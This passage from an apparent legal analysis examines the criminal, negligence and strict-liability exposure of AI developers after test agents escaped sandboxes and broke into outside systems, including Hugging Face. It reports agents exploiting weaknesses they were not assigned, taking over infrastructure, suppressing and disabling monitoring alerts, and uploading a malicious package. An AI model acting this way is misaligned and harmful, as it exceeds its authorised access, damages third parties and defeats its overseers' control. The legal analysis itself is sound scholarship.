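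The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to crash any of them. It had strong evidence that he intended the access, because he had designed the worm to spread to machines where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the offence, and the closest modern version, (a)(5)(C), also requires intent only for the access.

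Schneier's comparison does show that if somebody at OpenAI had wanted the agents to break into outside companies in general, it would be no defense that nobody there had Hugging Face in mind. Morris did not personally select each computer his worm entered, and the court did not require him to.

The comparison fails, though, on the main point, which is whether the access was intended. Morris released his worm onto the internet himself, from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to him at Cornell, and he wanted it to enter other people's machines. He misjudged how fast it would spread, so the damage was accidental. OpenAI assigned its agents to attack targets in its own test and tried to keep them away from everything else. As far as anyone has shown, it intended neither the access to outside systems nor the damage.

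The Act's history gives good reason to take this difference seriously. In 1986, Congress changed the required state of mind in (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally". According to a Senate report quoted by the Second Circuit, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) to support a possible case against AI developers. In *Bowen*, Porsche sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system, and a court held that the owner had adequately alleged intent. *Bowen* has the same limitation as *Morris*, because Porsche meant to send the update.

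The Irregular test, in which a model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, comes closer to *Morris* in that people named the target and wanted the model to break into it. But they thought the site was part of their own exercise, so this looks like the mistaken access that Congress meant to exclude.

### Whether warnings could supply the intent

OpenAI had some warning that its agents might ignore limits. Laurie Voss notes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the ExploitGym paper came out on 11 May with OpenAI staff among its sixteen authors. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the rest by exploiting weaknesses it wasn't assigned. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had also found the administrator takeover of Artifactory, and the company restarted its tests two days later.

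Voss concludes that OpenAI itself had said this could happen, but the paper is weak evidence for that conclusion. Exploiting an unintended weakness to win a flag in a test is very different from breaking into another company. The Artifactory takeover is better evidence because agents attacked infrastructure that was not a target, though it still belonged to OpenAI.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could use such facts to support a charge under (a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly caused damage. The prosecutor would argue that OpenAI consciously ignored a known risk by running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet.

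The wording of (a)(5)(B) is a serious obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, so a prosecutor who proved only that OpenAI was reckless would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

A court can also treat a defendant as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court discussed this doctrine, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests it could matter when a company gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids finding out how the agent achieves it. The law firm adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could also change the analysis when an agent does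 something its operator did not anticipate.

However, wilful blindness normally substitutes for knowledge, while most of the offences in the table require intentional access. The fraud offence accepts knowing access but also requires an intent to defraud. The offence of sending damaging code requires the sender to act knowingly and to intend the damage. Knowing of a risk is not enough on its own for any of the five.

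Warnings would matter much more if someone had let a break-in continue. If OpenAI's staff had learned on 11 July that agents were inside Hugging Face and had left them running to see how far they would get, a prosecutor could argue that the staff intended the access from that moment. But Hugging Face recorded the last intruder action on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week later.

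Cohen and colleagues advise developers to write down the risks, the containment measures and who approved them before testing a model with reduced safeguards. Such a record could show that a company took the danger seriously, but it could also prove that the company knew about the danger, so it helps only a developer whose precautions were adequate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In a case about shopping in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

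Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can do tasks on websites. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

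Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and vacated it on 4 August.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that this means a person. The assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

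The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-access claims, and sent the case back to the district court without a final judgment. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its own users.

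The ruling gives little reassurance to developers whose agents act without a user's direction. Perplexity avoided the "access" element because a user had assigned the task and the user's own browser had made the connection. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026). In the Hugging Face attack, no customer had asked the agents to do anything. They ran on OpenAI's compute and attacked from a container they had taken over. Ropes & Gray expect that the result could differ if a system contacts a third party's servers directly rather than through a user.

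Calling an agent a tool may even hurt its developer. A burglar's crowbar doesn't commit the burglary, so if nobody else was directing the agents, a court might treat OpenAI as the one that accessed Hugging Face. That would support the view that the developer is responsible for the access, but the prosecutor would still have the same problem proving intent. Another court might decide that nobody accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense, which seems an odd result given that the company had to rebuild its servers.

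When an agent has a user, the ruling may shift the legal risk to that user. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, for example, the Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class might count as the person who accessed the gym's booking software, but that user only asked for a place and did not intend a break-in.

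In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that continuing to access a website after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised, even if users have shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judges in *Amazon* distinguished the case but did not overrule it, so it is still relevant. If a victim sent such a letter to a developer and the developer kept the same agents running, the letter would help to prove the lack of permission and the developer's state of mind.

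### British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises much the same difficulty. Its basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access and to know that it is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so it would not matter that nobody had picked out Hugging Face, but somebody would still have to intend unauthorised access to something. Under section 3, recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised.

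In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in the Act and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. The firm also expects that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim the consequences were unforeseeable. That is probably right, but foreseeability does not make an accident intentional under the current section 1.

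### Suing under the CFAA

The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" sue for compensation and an injunction. The case must involve at least $5,000 of loss within a year or one of a few other harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public health. If the financial loss is the only qualifying harm, the victim can recover only economic damages.

Hugging Face would almost certainly meet the $5,000 threshold, because the cost of investigating and restoring its systems counts toward it. A person whose exposed credential the agents only tested might have lost nothing, and would probably not meet it.

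The larger obstacle is that a civil claim requires a "violation" of the Act. The plaintiff has a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor but still has to show that the defendant broke the Act with the intent it requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might rely on recklessness or foreseeability. The Act leaves little room for that, and it also bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim whose complaint is that OpenAI built a poor sandbox would do better to sue for negligence.

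### No charges so far

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but no prosecutor had announced charges against OpenAI or its staff by early December 2026. In August, Cohen and colleagues noted that no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system rather than a person causes an intrusion.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove. FBI director Patel's remarks in September suggest that he would rather pursue people who set out to commit crimes.

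California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued, although the agents had not attacked their computers. Hugging Face has not sued. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to do so, although he told CBS in August that he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable would spread. The CFAA gives victims two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

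## Judging whether the provider's controls were good enough

A victim who cannot prove that anybody intended a break-in may still have a claim for negligence, which requires only a failure to take reasonable care. The provider's access controls matter most to such a claim, because they are the main way to keep a model out of other people's systems. A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI is still hypothetical, but enough evidence is public to see where it would be strong or weak.

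The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by doing less than a reasonable party would have done, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A claim that fails on any of these points fails altogether, so a developer with very poor controls is not liable if its agents would have escaped from good ones too.

### Whether a developer owes care to strangers

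Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but in California that is not much of an obstacle to finding a duty of care. The duty of ordinary care applies to everyone, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the factors courts weigh when deciding whether to make an exception, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to the injury, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

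In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the same court distinguished people who create a risk from people who fail to protect someone against a risk that others created. People in the second group usually have no legal duty to protect the victim unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. OpenAI started the agents, so it created the risk. If a thief stole a developer's keys, the developer would argue that it had only failed to protect people from the thief.

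A developer's best argument against a duty is that it would have no limit. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. The court accepted that her illness was foreseeable but held that the employer owed her no duty, because the number of possible claims and the burden on employers would be too great. An agent on the internet can reach almost any computer, so the number of possible claims could also be very large. The California Attorney General makes a similar point against OpenAI, warning that a future loss of control could put any product that relies on a computer system at risk. A defense lawyer could quote that warning as a reason to limit the duty.

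I doubt a court would go that far, because the comparison with COVID-19 is weak.

Millions of workplaces had to stay open during the pandemic, but only a few companies run tests like OpenAI's, and those companies choose when to start them.

### Losses that are only financial

Damage is harder to establish for many victims of a break-in, because negligence law readily compensates injury to people and property but much less readily compensates purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that businesses with no injury to people or property could not recover lost income in negligence. It saw no workable way to decide how far such claims should extend.

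Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses, because the agents ran code on its own servers. If a court treats a compromised server as damaged property, Hugging Face can claim the cost of rebuilding it. But in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that a company that had lost its database had suffered no "direct physical loss". The court was interpreting the wording of an insurance policy, so its ruling does not settle the question for negligence. A Hugging Face user who lost only a day's work would be in much the same position as the businesses near the gas leak.

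California allows an exception where the parties have a special relationship, such as when a contractor's delay keeps a tenant's restaurant closed. The exception mainly helps people whom a transaction was meant to benefit, and OpenAI's test was not meant to affect Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have an easier claim in contract, depending on the terms OpenAI had accepted as its customer.

Courts in other states are more willing to allow such claims. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole personal data on about 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania health company and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the employees sue for purely financial losses, because the company had collected their data and so had a duty to store it with care. The result of a claim against an AI developer may therefore depend on which state's law applies.

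### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Foreseeability affects duty, breach and causation. California courts ask whether the general kind of event was foreseeable, not whether its exact details were. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth whose door had jammed. The companies responsible for the booth argued that nobody could have predicted the accident. The California Supreme Court sent the case to a jury, noting among other things that a car had already hit a booth in the same spot.

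OpenAI had an earlier warning when its package service was taken over, which its responders discovered on 5 July, two days before the restart. OpenAI could argue that the takeover affected only its own network and was less serious than an attack on another company. But agents had also used exposed credentials to send commands to Hugging Face on 26 May, so the strength of that argument depends largely on whether anyone at OpenAI noticed.

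The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing third parties' resources. The difference between ignoring a sign and missing it would be crucial to a criminal charge, but either could be enough for negligence, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have noticed and acted on.

A jury would also know what happened afterward, which makes any warning look clearer than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people to judge whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance thought the precaution was necessary, while more than half of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking it. An investigator can reduce this bias by writing down what OpenAI knew on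 7 July before reading about what happened next.

### The Hand formula

A breach requires some standard of how much care is enough. The best-known attempt to state one comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

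B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test whose workload installs software through a service that fetches packages from the internet. The developer could copy the packages in advance and cut the service's outside connection, which would cost $20,000 in staff time and delay. If agents escaped through the service, they would do $2 million of damage to strangers. These figures are invented, and the table assumes the precaution would always work.

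| Chance of an escape through the service | Expected loss (P × L) | Cost of the precaution (B) | Is the precaution due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 1% | $20,000 | $20,000 | Exactly balanced |
| 5% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The answer changes when the chance of an attack reaches 1 percent. An engineer who has never seen an agent attack the package service might honestly put the chance at 0.2 percent and leave the connection open. If agents take over the service the following week, that estimate is no longer believable, and leaving the connection open becomes negligent, even though the cost of the precaution and the possible damage haven't changed. The warnings OpenAI received before its restart matter so much because they bear on what estimate was believable.

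Precautions rarely work every time, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk. A $20,000 precaution is still worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an escape from 5 percent to 3 percent, which saves an expected $40,000, but not if it cuts the chance only to 4.5 percent, which saves an expected $10,000.

Repeating the test can also change the answer. Suppose the developer runs it 100 times and the same $20,000 precaution covers every run. At a 0.2 percent chance of escape per run, the expected loss is 100 × $4,000 = $400,000, twenty times the cost of the precaution. The chance of at least one escape is about 18 percent. A developer that judged each run separately would reject the precaution every time, even though it is worth buying for the 100 runs together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so a very small risk from each one would not have been a good excuse.

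L, the size of the possible loss, is just as uncertain. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI developers, Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the possible loss were $1 billion, the provider would be required to take the $20,000 precaution if it reduced the chance of disaster by even 1 in 50,000.

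At that level, the formula would seem to require almost any precaution, though not necessarily cancelling the test, because B includes whatever the developer gives up, and a cancelled test leaves everyone ignorant of what the model can do. The safeguards that OpenAI left out would also have added to B, since using them would have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI learned only afterwards how much those safeguards could have helped, so that finding is poor evidence of what the company knew in July.

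California's standard jury instruction asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and juries do not calculate any of this. The formula is more useful to an investigator, who can use it to see which assumption a verdict depends on and then look for evidence about that assumption.

### Whether a better control would have worked

The claimant must then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. Some obvious precautions fail this test. For example, removing the shared credential did not stop the agents from leaving messages in July, so a claimant who complained only about that credential would probably lose.

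Cutting the package service's outside connection is a much better candidate, since agents reached the internet through it. Monitoring is too, because agents got online early on 8 July and did not start running code at Hugging Face until 11 July, which left OpenAI about three days to notice and stop them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, reports the allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If that is true, the claimant could point to a precaution that OpenAI had considered necessary.

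California courts admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although those rules do not set the legal standard. The Supreme Court of California took that approach in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a police force's safety rules for emergency driving. One drawback is that a company may write weaker policies if it fears they will be used against it in court.

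Xinhua reports that, since the event, OpenAI has introduced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring. Under section 1151 of the California Evidence Code, a claimant cannot use such changes to prove that the company was negligent before making them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to leave a dangerous system unchanged until the trial ended.

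### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California avoided several of these difficulties in its complaint of 16 November 2026 by relying on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law instead of negligence. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under these laws, the state does not have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty or that Hugging Face's losses were more than financial.

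The case followed a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had demanded documents from OpenAI at the end of September. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

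The state's core allegation is that the attack was foreseeable. In support, it says that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably, that the company deliberately removes safeguards during training and experiments, and that it put growth ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. This allegation could succeed even if the attack was unforeseeable, because a company that promises constant oversight and does not provide it has misled people whether or not an agent escapes.

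The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those incidents were public, according to Xinhua's account of the filing. The total suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, but it does not show how serious the incidents were. An agent that opens a forbidden folder and an agent that attacks a hospital could both count as a loss of control. The total also does not show how many incidents affected outsiders or how many came before July. Later incidents are not evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen when it restarted its tests.

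Some of the state's other evidence has the same timing problem. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure supports the request for a court order, which concerns future risk, much better than it supports the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack.

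One detail in the complaint also does not fit well with the published timeline. The state says that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own alert of 19 July. The difference matters little to the outcome, since OpenAI found out about a week late in either version, but the state will need evidence for points like this.

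### What the state wants

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld such a claim against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous, and the companies had to pay towards removing it. OpenAI could answer that its agents invaded particular companies' servers rather than any public right. The state would reply that everyone with an internet connection now has to guard against OpenAI's experiments. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes this argument, objecting that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself.

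California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and restore the money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The $2,500 civil penalties apply separately to each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

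The total depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the maximum is 80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counts, the maximum is $44 million per defendant. Penalties for misleading statements can be higher still, because a court may count each time a statement reached the public as a violation. A California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million on a similar basis in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh.

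OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It also says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Even if all of this is true, it does not necessarily answer the complaint, because a company can publish a long report about one incident and still withhold documents about the others. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's allegations remained unproven.

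### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Other states have sued OpenAI, but mostly over what ChatGPT says to its users. Florida sued in June 2026, making ten claims, two of them for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. It also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

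Those cases may establish whether a developer owes a duty to the people who use its chatbot, but they are unlikely to establish how well it must contain an agent during a test, because the harms they describe came from conversations with a product already on the market.

CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on their safeguards. The FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so, like California's suit, it could address poor controls without a negligence claim. A subpoena does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

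### Blaming the machine

At a press conference about the California suit, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, already rules out that defense. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still raise most of the usual defenses.

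| What a developer might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to attack, so the agent is responsible | No |
| The company took reasonable care | Yes |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected this behaviour | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The agent would have escaped from a better sandbox too | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| The victim or someone else was also at fault | Yes |

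The first and third arguments can be hard to keep apart. A developer might say that the agent's plan was so inventive that no engineer could have predicted it. That is an argument about foreseeability, but it relies on the agent's independence. A sensible way to separate them is to ask whether the evidence helps show what the developer could have known. Test results and earlier incidents do, so a court should hear them, but a bare assertion that the model acted on its own does not.

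Even the permitted version has become weaker since July. A developer that tests a model for unexpected hacking skills has little reason to be surprised that it might have some, though the developer may still be surprised by how the model used them.

AB 316 may also fit California's own case less well than a suit by Hugging Face. Its text refers to harm to "the plaintiff", which plainly covers a suit by Hugging Face, but the plaintiff in California's case is the people of the state. OpenAI could argue that the rule was written for victims seeking compensation. This might matter little, because OpenAI's public reply to California's suit does not blame the agents.

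### Poor controls as a company's own wrong

A company's controls can be unlawful even if criminals did the damage. The leading American example is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's network three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment details from more than 619,000 customers, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued Wyndham, alleging that it had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, and failed to use firewalls between its hotels and its corporate network.

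Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, holding that being a less direct cause than the hackers "generally does not immunize liability from foreseeable harms". The hackers could be responsible for their crime and Wyndham for its poor security. This is a serious problem for the unauthorised-access view, which tends to assume that identifying an intruder settles who is to blame.

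The court's test for unfairness, which closely resembles the Hand formula, weighs the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security. The judges thought it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham, after the second attack at the latest, that its conduct might fail this test. A regulator looking at OpenAI's July restart would probably make the same point about the takeover of the package service.

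*Wyndham* is a limited precedent. The court was deciding only whether the FTC could bring the case, so it assumed the allegations were true, and the parties settled later that year without a fine. The statute also protects consumers and gives victims no right to sue. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a company to have reasonable security, because the order was too vague to enforce. If California wins, its judge will face the same difficulty. An order to test models safely would be too vague to enforce, and a clear order, such as one to cut the outside connection of every hacking test, might be out of date within a year.

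### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

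In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved badly. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic was candid in publishing this about its own product, but the finding concerns the models' behaviour, and a negligence claim would be about the people who connected them.

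Anthropic's position is in one way worse than OpenAI's, because the connection in its tests was already there, while OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to get out. An inexpensive script could try to contact an outside address before each run and cancel the test if it connected. If that costs $50 in staff time and a break-in would cost strangers $2 million, the check is worth making if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 40,000. Telling the models that nothing was real also increased the risk, because a model that believes this has less reason to limit its actions.

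A misconfiguration does not by itself prove negligence, because careful people make mistakes. Courts consider whether the organisation had a reasonable system for catching them. A developer would have a good defence if it ran the check and received a false result, but a poor one if it never ran the check, especially after an earlier incident of the same kind. If an outside evaluator set up the network, the evaluator may also be liable for part of the loss.

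### Official guidance on permissions

A court can judge a provider's controls against official security guidance, which is more definite than a general idea of reasonableness. The main American source is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its rule of least privilege, organisations should allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. This wording naturally covers an AI agent, although NIST wrote it before agents like OpenAI's existed. Under another control, organisations should block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception.

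The browser that OpenAI ran with full administrator rights would plainly fail the first rule, because the agent only needed to publish a post. The July message board is a harder case. Its agents had only the package-installing permissions that least privilege seems to allow, yet those were enough to leave messages and find a way out. Developers therefore have to check what a permission lets an agent do in practice rather than rely on its name.

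National cybersecurity agencies have given similar advice for AI. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), led by the British and American agencies, advises developers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, using fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents working together.

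This guidance doesn't bind private developers on its own, but a court may treat it as evidence of reasonable care, so following it would help a developer defend against a claim. Some legislatures go further. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. This defence gives companies a reason to adopt a framework, but it could also protect a developer that followed every general rule and ignored a specific warning about its own agents.

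### Whether common practice is an excuse

OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out raises an old question in negligence law: whether a company can be liable for omitting a precaution that most of its industry also omits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Without working radios, they had missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

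Common practice is still evidence, because if several careful developers with the same information all missed a danger, that suggests it was hard to see. The evidence is weaker when developers are competing to release models quickly, since each may have skipped the same precaution to save time. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, as OpenAI's statement might be read to mean, the problem was foreseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it showed that the labs recognised the problem only afterwards.

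The labs' failures also differed. Anthropic left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had already attacked the service through which they got out. A court could find one company careless and the other not, or find both careless for different reasons.

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other non-profits filed the suit that cites Anthropic's warning to investors. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs point to how widespread the problem is as a reason to restrain the whole industry. They allege that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and that the companies have no reliable way to prevent such events.

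Unlike California, the non-profits must show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. The state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice it is challenging. If the non-profits meet it, OpenAI will no longer be able to say in that case that anyone has singled it out.

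## Deciding whether to impose liability without fault

If a developer takes every precaution a careful company would take and its agents still break into a stranger's servers, a negligence claim would fail and the stranger would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay however good its controls were. This is the purest legal form of the developer-responsibility view. The developer chose to run the dangerous activity and hoped to gain from it, and the stranger had no say in that choice.

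American courts hold people who blast with dynamite liable for harm even when they aren't at fault. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today. He thinks negligence should remain the main rule, though he finds that more scholars favor a stricter one.

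### Rylands v. Fletcher

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) recounts the English case behind much of this law. Rylands owned a cotton mill and built a reservoir to supply it with water. Workers digging the reservoir found five old, badly filled mine shafts. Nobody knew that the shafts connected with Fletcher's coal mine. Water from the reservoir burst into the mine twice, and Fletcher had to close it.

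Fletcher won in the House of Lords in 1868, even though Rylands had not known about the connection. In the lower court, Judge Blackburn had stated the rule that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril, and is liable for the natural consequences if it gets out.

An AI agent in a sandbox fits those words well, but later judges narrowed the rule. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector. She lost because nothing had escaped from the premises. A claim over ROME's mining would fail for the same reason, since the mining took place on processors that ROME's developer was using. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole over a mile away. The tannery did not have to pay, because nobody could have foreseen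 that type of harm when the spills happened.

*Cambridge Water* would give developers little protection now. A defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm but need not have foreseen how it would happen, and since July 2026 every developer has known that an agent under test might break into somebody else's computers. *Transco v. Stockport* (2003) is a bigger obstacle for claimants, because the House of Lords limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to claimants with an interest in land. A company that stores its data on rented cloud servers would struggle to show such an interest.

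English law also partly supports the unauthorised-access view. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the flood ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The building's occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act.

UK Human Rights Blog acknowledges a case for a new strict liability rule for escaped AI agents, but says English judges are unlikely to create one. Most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and trespass to goods might cover those that could not.

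### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed the idea into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which some states call "ultrahazardous". Many judges use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The table applies them to testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against it |
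|---|---|---|
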